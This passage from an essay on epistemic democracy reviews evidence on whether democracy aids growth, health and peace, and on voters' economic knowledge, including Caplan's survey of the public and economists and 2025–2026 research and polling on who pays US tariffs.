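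Later work has mostly found a positive effect, but a smaller or less certain one. *Democracy Does Cause Growth: Comment* showed that dropping a few selected observations noticeably changes the original results. The economist Markus Eberhardt allowed the effect to vary by country and found an average long-run gain of about 10 percent. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026) also lets countries differ, and its estimates of the immediate effect are very similar to the original ones. But they are no longer statistically significant when the analysis is limited to countries whose regime changed. This is a serious weakness, because we can observe the effect of a regime change only in those countries.

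Estimates of democracy's benefits also depend on how researchers define democratisation. According to *Democracy Doesn't Always Happen Over Night*, studies that treat it as a single event substantially underestimate its benefits, because countries first go through a period of liberalisation that may or may not end in democracy. Campos (2026), in *The Political U*, treats hybrid regimes, which fall between democracy and autocracy, as a separate type. They last almost 15 years on average, compared with about 17 for autocracies and 23 for democracies, so they are not brief transitions. If hybrids have the weakest economies, a comparison of democracies with all other countries will partly measure how badly hybrids do.

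There may be too few countries to settle whether democracy makes countries richer. Doucette (2024), in *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*, tested the standard method on income and regime data for about 180 countries going back to 1800. Doucette paired each country's income history with the political history of a randomly chosen country, which removed any real connection between the two, then added an effect of known size and checked whether the method detected it. This was repeated 10,000 times for each size. For the method to detect the effect at least 80 percent of the time, democracy had to make countries about 16 percent richer, or about 24 percent richer with data for just 75 countries.

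Doucette estimated the real effect in many reasonable ways. The estimates averaged about 9 percent, and half fell between 5 and 13 percent. If 9 percent is right, a rough calculation from these figures suggests that the standard method would detect the effect only a little more than a third of the time. Only estimates above about 11 percent would be statistically significant, so the significant estimates would all be too high. Researchers who publish mainly significant results would therefore exaggerate the effect.

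This does not directly refute Acemoglu and colleagues, whose model uses past incomes differently. But it is a good reason to put more weight on the general finding that democracy probably helps growth than on any particular figure. Democracy can raise growth on average even though China has grown rapidly under one-party rule and some democracies have done badly.

### Infant deaths and war

Democracies have lower infant mortality than other countries, but they are also richer on average. In 2006, the political scientist Michael Ross argued that much of the apparent advantage came from missing data. Earlier studies had tended to leave out non-democracies where few children died, and when Ross included them, he found that democracy had little or no effect on child deaths.

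A later study by the economist Masayuki Kudamatsu used surveys from 28 African countries to compare babies born to the same mother before and after her country democratised. Kudamatsu found that democratisation after the Cold War reduced infant mortality by 1.2 percentage points, or about 12 percent of the average rate. This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of countries because the mother's background is the same for both babies, although other things were changing in these countries at the same time.

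Studies usually find that established democracies rarely, if ever, go to war with each other. This gives Estlund only limited support, because a government that never attacks democracies but often attacks other countries has not avoided war. Political scientists agree much less about whether democracies are more peaceful overall. Trade and the alliances that many democracies formed against the Soviet Union may also help explain the peace between them.

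Too little data is a severe problem in research on civil wars. Doucette found that the standard method can reliably detect an effect only if democracy makes a civil war at least 80 percent less likely to start. If the average risk were 2 percent a year, for example, democracy would have to reduce it to 0.4 percent or less. A study using this method may therefore find no effect even if democracy greatly reduces the risk.

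### Is it the voters?

Researchers cannot randomly assign countries to democracy or dictatorship, as they can assign patients to a drug or a placebo. Countries that become democratic may already have had better schools or stronger courts, or the fall of a dictator may coincide with peace or the end of sanctions. Controlling for such factors helps only if researchers know about them and can measure them.

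Economists sometimes look for a source of democratisation that has nothing to do with a country's own economy. Acemoglu and colleagues use regional waves, on the theory that countries are more likely to democratise when their neighbours do. They again find an effect of similar size. But this method works only if regional waves do not affect growth in other ways. In Eastern Europe after 1989, democracy arrived together with the end of central planning and new access to Western markets. The study allows for past incomes in the region, which helps but may not account for everything that came with the wave.

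Even if democracy does cause growth, voters may not deserve the credit, because democracies usually also have independent courts, a free press and parliaments that can investigate ministers. In *How Does Democracy Cause Growth?*, Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt (2024) try to separate the effects of these institutions using detailed ratings of countries between 1959 and 2018. They estimate the effect of improving one institution while allowing for the state of the others.

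The researchers find that freedom of expression, freedom of association and parliamentary checks on the government have the largest long-run effects. Clean elections add a steady 5 percent or so to income, starting within about ten years. Courts that can restrain the government have a large effect at first, but it fades after about three decades. Surprisingly, the rule of law has no additional effect once the researchers account for these checks.

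The study cannot show that free speech matters and voting doesn't. It leaves out the right to vote and the election of the head of government, because nearly every country in the data has both and they change too little over time. Researchers therefore can't use it to find out what would happen if a country kept its free press and abolished elections. The broader "electoral" part of democracy, with a long-run gain of about 30 percent, seems to matter more than the "liberal" part of courts and other checks, with a gain of about 18 percent. But the electoral part includes free expression and association as well as elections. When Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt average the effect of free expression over all countries, they cannot distinguish it statistically from zero, so their case depends on how the effect grows over decades.

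Brazil's switch from paper ballots to electronic voting in the 1990s provides a cleaner test of the effects of voting. The paper ballots were complicated, and many people with little education had been spoiling them by mistake, so the machines in effect gave them the vote. The economist Thomas Fujiwara found that states then spent more on health care. Less educated mothers made more prenatal visits and had fewer underweight babies, while more educated mothers saw no such improvement.

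Here the courts and newspapers stayed much the same, and what changed was whose votes counted. This is good evidence that elections make governments pay attention to voters. But governments may have been responding to what these voters wanted for themselves, rather than to their judgement of what was best for Brazil. Sen's explanation of how democracies prevent famine likewise requires only that voters would punish a government for letting people starve. Voters don't have to know which policies would prevent famine, because officials who fear losing office have a reason to find out.

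Estlund can accept much of this. He counts any law or policy as democratic if its authority ultimately comes from elections, and that includes the rules of an appointed agency. A good record would therefore support the whole system, whichever part was responsible. It would give less support to defences that rely on the jury theorem, because those defences require the voters themselves to be competent.

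### Do voters pick the candidate who is better for growth?

Berger and Sales, in *Testing Epistemic Democracy's Claims for Majority Rule*, look for evidence about voters directly. Voters disagree about abortion and gun control, but nearly all of them want the economy to grow. So Berger and Sales ask whether elections tend to favour the candidate who is better on such a shared aim, leaving everything else aside. They show that this will happen under four assumptions:

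1. Believing that a candidate is better on the issue never makes a voter less likely to support her, and makes some voters more likely to.
2. Voters are more likely to believe that she is better if she really is.
3. Her actual superiority affects their votes only through what they believe.
4. Once we fix which candidate is really better, votes are independent.

The proof multiplies the difference that the truth makes to voters' beliefs by the difference that those beliefs make to their votes. Suppose voters have a 60 percent chance of believing that a candidate is better for growth if she is, and a 45 percent chance if she isn't. Suppose also that 55 percent of those who believe it vote for her, and 45 percent of those who don't. Being better for growth then raises her expected vote by 0.15 × 0.10, or 1.5 percentage points, from 49.5 to 51 percent. With millions of independent voters, that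 would be enough to turn near-certain defeat into near-certain victory.

These assumptions are much weaker than those of the jury theorem. Berger and Sales note that voters would satisfy the second if they had a 2 percent chance of believing the candidate was better when that was true and a 1 percent chance when it was false. Such voters would almost never recognise the better candidate. The result shows that being better on a shared aim improves a candidate's chances, but not that the better candidate usually wins.

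Their evidence comes from surveys of American voters in presidential elections. In the basic model, which covers 1956 to 2016, the coefficient on growth in disposable income is 0.187, so each extra percentage point of growth in the past year raises the odds of a vote for the president's party by about 21 percent, allowing for the voter's party, race and personal finances. When they add voters' beliefs about whether the economy improved over the past year, the coefficient falls to 0.004, practically zero. They take this as a sign that growth influences votes by changing what people believe about the economy.

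The two figures come from different periods, because the survey has asked about the national economy only since 1980, but this difference probably doesn't explain the fall. When voters' expectations for the coming year replace their beliefs about the past one, the coefficient for elections since 1980 is still 0.159. So voters' beliefs about the past year account for the effect.

To see how much these beliefs matter, Berger and Sales replaced each election's beliefs with the average for the whole period, as if voters had no information about the current economy. According to the model, this would have reversed the popular vote in 1980, 1992, 2000, 2008 and 2016. When they instead moved beliefs away from the average by a typical amount, the change could swing any of the ten elections. Their more cautious estimate is three to eight elections. In 2000 and 2016 the winner of the popular vote lost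 the presidency in the Electoral College, so the voters' information did not decide who governed.

The study gives good evidence that voters know something about the economy. Their beliefs about the past year follow actual income growth fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.67. Berger and Sales also compared groups by age, class, education and other traits, and found none whose beliefs moved in the opposite direction to actual growth. People can notice whether they and their neighbours are taking home more pay without understanding economics.

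But the thousands of survey answers come from only ten elections since 1980, and national income growth has only one value for each election, so other differences between the elections could distort the results. People who support the president for other reasons may also say the economy is doing well, and allowing for party loyalty may not fully remove this bias.

A more basic difficulty is that the survey measures whether voters know that the economy grew, while the theory is about whether they know which candidate would be better for growth. If a fall in the world price of oil raises everyone's income, for example, voters may reward a president who did nothing to cause it and reject a challenger with a better plan. Berger and Sales cite research suggesting that presidents have some control over the economy, so past growth is some evidence of ability, though it may not be very good evidence.

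Williams raises a different objection, that the growth candidate may not be the right one. In some elections, other issues matter more. If a candidate would raise growth by half a percentage point but also start an unjust war, competent voters should reject her. Even when the growth candidate is the right choice, the reasons may have nothing to do with growth, and people who voted on the economy would then have been right by accident.

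This shows decisively that the study does not prove voters are competent in general. It is a much weaker objection to the narrower claim that, other things being equal, being better for growth helps a candidate win.

### Short memories and shark attacks

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels are much less impressed by economic voting. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), they argue that American voters respond mainly to income growth in the months before an election and largely ignore the rest of the president's term. Suppose incomes grow 3 percent a year for one president's first three years and not at all in the fourth, while under another president they stagnate for three years and then grow 3 percent in the fourth. Incomes rise about 9 percent under the first president and 3 percent under the second, but short-sighted voters will prefer the second. Presidents may also learn to time good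 news for election years.

Berger and Sales point out that even Achen and Bartels exempt economic voting from their criticism of optimistic accounts of democracy. But their own main measure is income growth over a single year, so it cannot show whether voters judge a whole term correctly.

Achen and Bartels' most famous example is a series of shark attacks that killed four people off the coast of New Jersey in July 1916. Frightened tourists stayed away from the resorts. Achen and Bartels estimate that the attacks lowered President Woodrow Wilson's share of the vote in the beach counties by about three percentage points that November, though he could hardly have prevented them. If voters punish presidents for shark attacks, they may also punish them for droughts and recessions that no president could have avoided, and we will learn little from election results about how well anyone governed.

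Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall re-examined the claim in 2018, using every fatal shark attack in American history and the county results of every presidential election from 1872 to 2012. They found little sign that attacks hurt the president's party. The effect in New Jersey became smaller and less certain when they analysed it in other reasonable ways, and some of the evidence from individual towns depended on errors about changes in town borders. In elections in places without any attacks, differences between coastal and inland counties as large as the one in New Jersey often appeared by chance.

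Achen and Bartels defended their result in a reply, but Fowler and Hall have the stronger argument. One election in one state is weak evidence for a general claim about voters, especially when the same pattern appears without shark attacks. Their criticism removes a striking example of voter irrationality, but it doesn't show that voters are good at working out what presidents are responsible for. The separate evidence that voters have short memories is a more serious problem for treating elections as verdicts on a government's record.

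### Do people agree on what counts as a disaster?

Williams thinks even Estlund's list is more controversial than it looks. Some people might limit it to war, genocide and similar violence, because they don't think an epidemic is as bad as a genocide. Others might add suicides and drug overdoses, which can kill as many people as an epidemic. Everybody would include the world wars, but some would leave out the American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, because far fewer people died in them or because they think those wars were justified. A list that includes too many events could make a reliable democracy look unreliable, and one that includes too few could make an unreliable democracy look reliable.

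One could score each democracy twice, once on a strict list and once on a lenient one. Williams replies that some people will find the strict list not strict enough and others will find the lenient one too demanding, so we would need further lists without end.

This objection matters only if the answer changes from one plausible list of disasters to another. If democracies had fewer disasters than dictatorships whether or not we counted overdoses and the Iraq war, we wouldn't need to agree on whether to count them. For war, the answer may depend on the list. Democracies would look excellent if we counted only wars between democracies, but not if we counted every war they chose to start. On famine, people mostly disagree about whether a country was a democracy, rather than whether famine is bad.

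Williams's objection to the next step is much stronger. Even if democracies do avoid disasters, they might do so because people pay attention when they have a lot to lose. Voters who would never read a report on steel imports may follow the news closely when war or famine threatens, and politicians know this. Good performance on disasters would then be a poor guide to how democracies handle ordinary questions, where people have less to lose.

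India avoided a famine like China's, but its ordinary death rate was higher. In 1989, Sen and the economist Jean Drèze calculated that about 3.9 million fewer people would have died in India each year if its death rate had matched China's. Every eight years, that difference added up to about as many deaths as China's famine had caused. Steady deaths from hunger and disease make less dramatic news than a famine, and Indian voters and newspapers had put much less pressure on their governments to prevent them. The comparison shows that a democracy can avoid a terrible disaster while failing badly at something closely related, even when almost everyone shares the aim of keeping people alive. It doesn't show that dictatorship is better for health, since many dictatorships have done far worse than China.

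A more modest democrat could value democracy only for avoiding disasters, without inferring that it also answers ordinary questions well. Williams doubts that this would be enough, because the case for rule by experts would become very strong if voters chose badly on everything else. Jay adds that if avoiding disasters is largely a factual matter, some people may well be experts at it, and we should want institutions that use their expertise.

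The modest democrat can reasonably answer that avoiding disasters may depend on leaders fearing the voters. Experts who could not lose office might have less reason to provide famine relief, even if they knew more about it. Nobody can check this against the record, however, because no modern state uses a test of political knowledge to decide who may vote. The governments that democracies have outperformed are mostly dictatorships, juntas and one-party states, whose leaders rarely gained power by demonstrating wisdom.

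## Surveys of what voters know about trade and the economy

Brennan's objection to the mathematical arguments, that voters often share the same mistakes, needs evidence about real voters. The economist Bryan Caplan tries to supply it for economics in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*. Caplan writes that pollsters can easily find out what voters believe, but that it is much harder to decide which of those beliefs are true. He proposes two tests for deciding this.

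Some surveys test whether voters know recorded facts. In one American survey, 41 percent thought foreign aid was one of the two largest areas of the federal budget, while only 14 percent named Social Security, the public pension system. Social Security was the largest programme, and foreign aid took about 1 percent of the budget. Brennan, in *Let's Keep Democracy*, gives similar examples from the Brexit referendum. British voters greatly overestimated how many EU immigrants lived in the country and how much China invested there, and greatly underestimated how much the EU invested.

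Some of these errors may have little to do with politics. Psychologists have found that people overestimate small percentages and underestimate large ones on all sorts of subjects, so a voter who puts EU immigrants at 15 percent of the population instead of 5 may just be bad at percentages. But that can't explain answers that put foreign aid above Social Security, because pulling every number towards the middle would not change their order.

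Researchers can't look up the effect of immigration on wages in an almanac, so for questions like this Caplan uses a second standard, expert opinion. Researchers ask people who are unusually likely to know the answer, then check whether the public agrees. Caplan admits that experts are sometimes wrong, but thinks they are probably right when they disagree with everyone else.

### The Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy

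Caplan's main evidence comes from a 1996 telephone survey by the *Washington Post*, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University. Interviewers reached 1,510 members of the public by random dialling. They also spoke to 250 economists, chosen at random from American Economic Association members who had a PhD, worked full-time as economists and specialised in domestic policy. Caplan (2001) explains in *What Makes People Think like Economists?* that the survey was unusual because both groups answered the same questions.

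The interviewers first said that some problems always keep the economy from being as good as it might be. They then read out a list of possible reasons, such as "there are too many immigrants", and asked whether each was a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason at all. Other questions asked whether something was good or bad for the economy or made little difference. Caplan scored most answers from 0 to 2. These are the averages for the questions on trade and foreigners, with one on education for comparison:

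| Question | Meaning of 0 and 2 | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies are sending jobs overseas | Not a reason / major reason | 1.59 | 0.47 |
| There are too many immigrants | Not a reason / major reason | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| Foreign aid spending is too high | Not a reason / major reason | 1.52 | 0.15 |
| Education and job training are inadequate | Not a reason / major reason | 1.57 | 1.63 |
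| Trade agreements with other countries | Bad / good for the economy | 1.34 | 1.87 |
| Effect of trade agreements on US jobs | Cost jobs / helped create jobs | 0.64 | 1.47 |

Forty-seven percent of the public thought that "too many immigrants" was a major reason for the economy's problems, while 80 percent of the economists thought it was not a reason at all. The two groups agreed about education. In a blog post, *A Deeper Look at Economic Bias*, Caplan compared how the groups ranked all 18 possible problems and found a correlation of 0.30, so the rankings were slightly similar.

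Caplan concludes that ordinary people are much more suspicious of markets and foreigners than economists are, and more pessimistic about the economy. The public's answers on trade agreements are less hostile than this suggests. The averages and the spread of the answers imply that about 60 percent of the public thought trade agreements were good for the economy, and that a little over half thought they had cost American jobs. Some people must have believed both, and the two beliefs are consistent, because an agreement can close factories and also lower prices. Among the economists, roughly half thought trade agreements had helped to create jobs, and about 40 percent thought they had made little difference.

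### Could the economists be the biased ones?

Economists may like free trade because it harms other people rather than them. They have comfortable jobs that imports rarely threaten. In the survey, 95 percent of the economists were men, compared with 47 percent of the public, and the economists' households were much richer.

To test this, Caplan (2002), in *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics*, estimated how an economist's answers would differ from those of a non-economist with the same income, job security, recent and expected income growth, race and sex. The gap shrank only slightly, so Caplan rejects the idea that self-interest accounts for the whole disagreement. Conservative ideology doesn't explain it either, since 38 percent of the economists were Democrats and only 20 percent were Republicans. When Caplan also adjusted for party and ideology, the gap grew a little.

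Members of the public thought more like economists if they were better educated, were male, had secure jobs, or had seen or expected their incomes to rise. High income by itself made little difference. Caplan estimates that each step on a seven-step scale of education had 9.3 percent as much effect as a PhD in economics. A college degree is three steps above a high-school diploma, so it would move someone a little over a quarter of the way towards the economists' views.

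This is good evidence that economists aren't just expressing the opinions of rich men with safe jobs. It can't show whether their training taught them all the same mistake, because every economist in the survey had that training. The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman raised this worry in a published exchange with Caplan, arguing that a degree certifies only that someone has absorbed what the teachers believe, and that Caplan would not defer so readily to economists trained in the Soviet Union. The comparison is somewhat unfair to American economists, who can publish evidence that their colleagues are wrong and often do. But it shows why agreement among experts is less reassuring when they all learned from the same textbooks. Estlund, also in the exchange, added that economists might share some other trait that nobody has thought to control for, and that a full test of political competence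 would have to include moral questions.

### Later comparisons

More recent surveys have found equally large gaps. Chicago Booth's *Economists versus everyone else* describes a comparison by Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales, who asked a representative sample of American households 19 questions that had also been put to a panel of 41 senior economists. The share agreeing with a statement differed between the two groups by 35 percentage points on average. About three-quarters of the public thought a "Buy American" policy would be good for manufacturing employment, compared with 11 percent of the economists. Nearly all the economists thought the North American Free Trade Agreement had made Americans better off on average, but a much smaller share of the public did.

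Sapienza and Zingales also told some people what the experts thought before asking for their opinions, and this made little difference. The researchers suspected that ordinary people doubted the assumptions behind the economists' answers. For example, a steelworker and an economist could agree about how "Buy American" would affect the local steel mill and still answer differently, because the economist may also be thinking of the car-parts factories that would pay more for steel and of other countries that might buy fewer American goods in return.

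The economist Stefanie Stantcheva asked large samples of Americans how they thought trade worked and what policies they wanted. She found that their views didn't depend only on their own jobs. Many people believed both that trade makes the economy more efficient and that it harms some workers, and people supported open trade more if they thought the government could compensate those who lost out. These beliefs are close to what economics textbooks teach. People who hold them can understand a trade agreement and still oppose it if they don't expect the government to provide that compensation.

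### Who pays for a tariff?

In 2025 the United States raised its tariffs to their highest levels since the 1930s, and President Trump repeatedly said that foreign countries were paying them. In a January 2026 survey of 2,203 adults, reported in Manak's *What Americans Really Think About Trade and Tariffs*, nearly half described a tariff as a tax on foreign products that Americans buy, and about two in five described it as a fee that foreigners pay. The tax description was chosen by 59 percent of Democrats, while 51 percent of Republicans chose the fee. By August, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Before the Midterms* (2026), the public was evenly split, at 41 to 40 percent.

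The question is harder to mark than it sounds because it can mean either who hands over the tariff or who bears its cost. Suppose a foreign mill sells steel for $100 a unit and the United States imposes a 25 percent tariff. The American importer hands the money to the customs service, so legally an American always pays. If the mill keeps charging $100, the importer also bears the whole $25 cost. But the mill might cut its price to $88 to keep its customer. The tariff is then $22, and the importer pays $110 in total. The importer pays $10 more than before the tariff and the mill receives $12 less, so the mill bears more than half of the tariff.

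In early 2026, economists seemed to agree that foreign sellers had cut their prices very little in response to US tariffs. Amiti, Flanagan and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?* that nearly 90 percent of the burden fell on American firms and consumers. Gita Gopinath and Brent Neiman estimated 94 percent in NBER's *The Pass-Through of US Tariffs* (2026), and researchers at the Kiel Institute in Germany estimated 96 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Americans Bear Almost All the Cost of Trump Tariffs, Study Shows* (2026). In February, CNN (2026) called it a "simple fact" that the country imposing a tariff bears almost all of the cost.

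Then Freund (2026), in *Tariff Incidence and Market Power*, estimated that foreign exporters had absorbed 40 to 50 percent of the increase. Freund thinks the other studies were right about the typical supplier but wrong about the total, because they gave a tiny supplier as much weight as a huge one. If nine small suppliers each sell $1 million of goods and don't cut their prices, while a giant sells $91 million and absorbs half the tariff, the ten suppliers pass on an average of 95 percent of the tariff to Americans. But if we count each dollar of trade equally, Americans bear only about 55 percent. In a column on the research, *Foreign exporters absorbed nearly half of the 2025 US tariff shock*, Freund notes that real trade is also very unequal, with the top 1 percent of products making up over half of American imports by value. Chinese toy makers absorbed roughly 80 percent of their tariff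 increase, and South Korean car makers about half.

Freund's estimate may also need revision. Durante and York point out in *Exporters Bore Higher Share of the 2025 Tariffs than Previously Estimated* that if importers switched to cheaper and worse versions of a product, its average price would fall even if no seller cut prices. Freund adjusts for some of this but can't rule it out completely. American companies also own some of the foreign exporters, so Americans may bear part of the cost attributed to foreigners.

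A pollster who marked answers in February 2026 would therefore have had good reason to mark "foreigners pay" wrong and "Americans pay" right. If Freund is right, though, neither answer is very good, because both pay. The January and August surveys didn't offer a shared burden as a main choice. A March poll of voters did, and Columbia Gorge News reports that 38 percent chose it, while 42 percent said American consumers mainly paid, 8 percent said American businesses and 12 percent said foreign countries. The polls covered somewhat different groups of people, but the choice of answers is probably the main reason 40 percent said foreigners pay in one and only 12 percent in the other. Stanford Public Pulse's *Basic Attitudes Toward Tariffs* likewise finds that opinions vary with how pollsters explain what a tariff is. In an essay for Econlib, Caplan similarly criticizes a trade poll for offering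 no middle position between free trade and its rejection.

People do better when asked whether tariffs raised prices. Messinger (2026), in *75% of Americans Say Tariffs Will Be Important to Their Vote*, reports that 74 percent said in September 2026 that they had. Economists on both sides of the dispute about who pays would agree. Amiti, Heise and Weinstein (2026), in *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-Through into Consumer Prices*, estimate that a 10 percent tariff on all imports would raise the prices of consumer goods by about 2.6 percent within a year. Part of the rise comes from American producers, who pay more for imported parts and can charge more when foreign rivals become expensive. Freund also thinks that retail prices rose, though modestly. But shoppers can't see which price rises the tariffs caused, so some of them may have been right only because they blamed tariffs for inflation in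 general.

### Facts, causes and verdicts

Surveys about trade mix three kinds of question, which differ in how far reasonable people can agree on the answers.

Some survey questions are about recorded facts, such as the tariff on a particular product. An official schedule usually settles these, but only if the question is precise. Suppose voters were asked for the highest average American tariff in 2025. Smith (2026), in *The gap between statutory and actual tariff rates*, gives a peak of 32.8 percent, in April. Amiti, Heise and Weinstein give a peak of about 16 percent, in September, after leaving out a spike in tariffs on China that lasted about five weeks. Both figures are for the rates the government announced. According to Smith, the government collected less than half of what those rates implied over the year, because of exemptions and other gaps between the schedule and what importers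 paid. All these figures can be correct, so the question's writer would have to specify which one counts.

Records alone can't settle causal claims, such as whether a tariff raises prices or saves jobs, because someone has to estimate what would have happened without the tariff. Sometimes the evidence is strong enough that nearly everyone accepts the answer. In other cases, such as the share of a tariff that foreigners pay, a new method can change the estimate by 40 percentage points in a few months.

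Verdicts, such as "trade is good for the economy", also require people to decide what matters. An economist may take "the economy" to mean total income, which makes the statement a causal claim. A voter may be thinking about whether ordinary people can find secure work. If a trade agreement raises total income by $2 billion but closes the main employer in 30 towns, the two can agree on every figure and still give opposite answers. Some of the questions in Caplan's survey also contain a verdict. Someone who calls "foreign aid spending is too high" a major reason for the economy's problems may have no theory about how aid slows growth, and may just be expressing dislike of foreign aid.

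Polls from autumn 2026 suggest that party loyalty affects people's verdicts on tariffs far more than their beliefs about prices. Goddard (2026), in *74% of Americans Say Trump’s Tariffs Raised Prices*, reports that 84 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said tariffs had raised the prices people pay, a gap of 18 points. The gap was 57 points when the Pew Research Center asked about the overall effect on the country. TerBush (2026), in *A majority of Americans say Trump’s tariff policies will have mostly negative*, reports that 83 percent of Democrats and 26 percent of Republicans expected it to be mostly negative. Many Republicans must therefore think that the tariffs raise prices but are not mainly harmful. They could be misinformed about the benefits, or they could care more than Democrats do about what they expect the tariffs to achieve.

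Knowing about causes also isn't enough to decide what to do. In the August survey, 83 percent of those who worried about affording groceries and other goods said tariffs made these goods more expensive. But only 28 percent of all adults wanted the next president to remove every tariff on Canada. Caplan could fairly reply that people's views on policy still depend partly on what they believe about causes, and that false beliefs will lead them to support policies that don't do what they want.

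### How economists changed their minds about Chinese imports

Expert opinion is a good standard only if the experts are right, and many of them were wrong about one important question on trade. In the 1990s, most economists thought that imports from poorer countries had only a small effect on American workers as a whole, and that those who lost their jobs would find others fairly soon.

In 2013 David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson published a study of 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. Some had specialised in goods that China began to export in enormous quantities, such as furniture and clothing. Factories might also have closed because Americans were buying less of what they made, so the economists used the growth of China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the effect of Chinese competition. The more exposed places lost more manufacturing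 jobs and had higher unemployment and lower wages. The economists attributed about a quarter of the national fall in manufacturing employment to Chinese imports. They later found that the harm to the worst-hit places lasted more than a decade after the imports began to surge.

Comparing places can't by itself show the effect on the whole country, because cheap imports may have helped firms and shoppers everywhere. In a 2019 study, Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro used a model of the whole economy to estimate that Chinese competition had cost about 550,000 manufacturing jobs, fewer than other researchers had found, but that Americans overall had gained slightly. Most economists still think that trade brings more gains than losses in total, but they have changed their view of how large and lasting the losses are for the people who bear them. Paul Krugman, who won a Nobel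 prize for his work on trade, wrote in 2019 that he and other economists had missed a crucial part of the story by paying too little attention to particular industries and towns.

This doesn't prove the public was right in 1996, because the survey asked about the economy at that time and most of the surge in Chinese imports came after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. People who worried about jobs going overseas may also have had bad reasons. But if an examiner in 2000 had asked whether import competition could damage a town for more than a decade, many economists would have said no, and voters who said yes would have been wrong by Caplan's method. The economists' mistake directly concerned the kind of question the steel tariff raises, which is how much the mill towns stand to lose.

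Economists found the mistake themselves by collecting better data, and voters have no comparable way to check their beliefs. Caplan's presumption in favour of the experts is therefore still reasonable for causal questions, but it should be much weaker where the experts have assumed something without measuring it, as they had with how quickly workers find new jobs.

### What people answer when someone pays them to be right

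A wrong answer in a survey doesn't always show a false belief. Some people who know that unemployment fell under a president they dislike may say it rose to criticise him. Political scientists call this partisan cheerleading.

Researchers can test whether people's survey answers reflect party loyalty rather than belief by paying them for correct answers. John Bullock, Alan Gerber and two colleagues did this in 2015, using questions on which Democrats and Republicans usually disagree. Small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties by more than half. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for "don't know" answers, the gap shrank by about 80 percent. Many people who had given confident partisan answers therefore seem to have known that they weren't sure. Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna also found that payments reduced the gap on questions about economic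 conditions under President George W. Bush. In their study, even asking people to be accurate, without paying them, reduced it.

Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar, however, found in 2021 that much of the partisan gap remained when they paid people for correct answers. Many partisans therefore probably do believe different things. People who want the money may also give the answer they expect the researchers to reward, even if they don't believe it.

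These experiments are a good reason not to take the party split over who pays for tariffs entirely at face value. Manak reports another sign that tariff opinions follow party. Researchers told some people that a president was a Democrat, others that he was a Republican, and others nothing about his party, then asked whether he should be able to raise tariffs. Both Democrats and Republicans were less willing to let a president from the other party raise them. That question was about the president's power, though, not about what tariffs do.

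Nobody could run a fair experiment that pays people for correct answers about who bears the cost of the 2025 tariffs, because the researchers would have to decide which answer is correct. In February 2026 they would probably have chosen "Americans", and Freund's study would later have given some of the unpaid respondents grounds to dispute that choice. Paid experiments therefore help most with recorded facts, where the correct answers are already known.

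It is also unclear whether paid or unpaid survey answers are a better guide to how people vote. Paying people for correct answers may reveal what they know, but nobody pays them to vote accurately. If a Republican privately believes that Americans bear most of the cost of tariffs but votes as though foreigners did, the unpaid answer is the better guide. If people cheer for their party in surveys but think harder when they vote, the paid answer is better.

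### Ignorance or irrationality?

Caplan thinks that voters' economic mistakes are irrational. Voters believe what they like, and it feels better to blame foreigners for our problems than to blame ourselves. They can do this because one vote hardly ever decides an election, so a false belief about trade does an individual voter almost no harm. Someone who underestimates the benefits of immigration will probably live just as they would have otherwise, whereas underestimating the dangers of drinking can ruin a person's life.

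Friedman suggests a simpler explanation, that most voters have never come across the economists' arguments. He recalls a conference in honour of Peter Bauer, an economist who argued that foreign aid does harm. The economists there wondered why Scandinavian countries kept giving so much aid, and suggested various selfish and emotional motives. Friedman asked whether anyone had translated Bauer's work into Finnish, Norwegian or Swedish. The case for free trade is also counterintuitive, and Adam Smith needed a long book to explain it because not everybody could see it after a minute's thought.

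Caplan replies that people who were merely ignorant would be unsure and glad to hear a new argument. But in his experience as a teacher, many students who know nothing about international trade are certain that it is harmful and get angry when he disagrees. Their confidence needs explaining, but people can be confident because they don't know how much they are missing, and a student may get angry at the suggestion that her father's job was not worth saving. It also matters which information people lack. Sapienza and Zingales found that hearing what economists think changed few minds, but they didn't teach anyone the economists' reasons, so their result doesn't refute Friedman.

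Whether voters share a mistake out of ignorance or wishful thinking makes no difference to the majority's accuracy on a particular question. Overcoming Bias' *Are The Big Four Econ Errors Biases?* accordingly suggests calling such mistakes "correlated errors" if their cause is ignorance. But the cause affects whether the errors will last. Better teaching and journalism could correct many of them if Friedman is right, but voters will resist the lesson if Caplan is right. Caplan concludes that we should leave fewer decisions to voters.

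### Parents, cars and the choice of questions

Even if voters are as ignorant of economics as these surveys suggest, Estlund doubts we can infer that they are bad at voting. In the Cato Unbound exchange with Caplan, he imagines testing parents on child development, nutrition, medicines and household safety. Most would probably do badly, but he would not conclude that most parents do a bad job of raising their children.

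The comparison with parents helps distinguish knowing the theory of a task from being able to do it. But parents have advantages that voters lack. They see every day whether their child is eating, sleeping and growing, and can change what they do in response. If the child has a fever, they can take her to a doctor, and they care a great deal about whether the doctor is good. A voter who supports a tariff may never find out what it did, and will hardly suffer personally for voting the wrong way.

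The philosopher Loren Lomasky pointed out to Caplan that voters do have something like the doctor, because they elect representatives who have time to study trade and can hire economists. Americans in national elections choose between candidates, not policies, and many can't even name their member of Congress, so they are in no position to dictate trade policy. Caplan answered that politicians still have a reason to take popular positions, because these win votes from the minority who pay attention. If Caplan is right, voters' mistakes about trade will affect policy even though most voters don't follow it, whereas a parent's mistaken theory of fevers doesn't affect what a good doctor prescribes.

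Estlund's other puzzle is about how researchers choose their questions. To find out whether people understand cars, you probably wouldn't ask what tyres are made of or what goes in the fuel tank, because nearly everyone knows. You would ask how the clutch works, and many people would look ignorant. If everybody knew about clutches, you could ask about something harder. Some people will always know more than others, so a test designed to tell them apart will always make some of them look ignorant, however much they all know.

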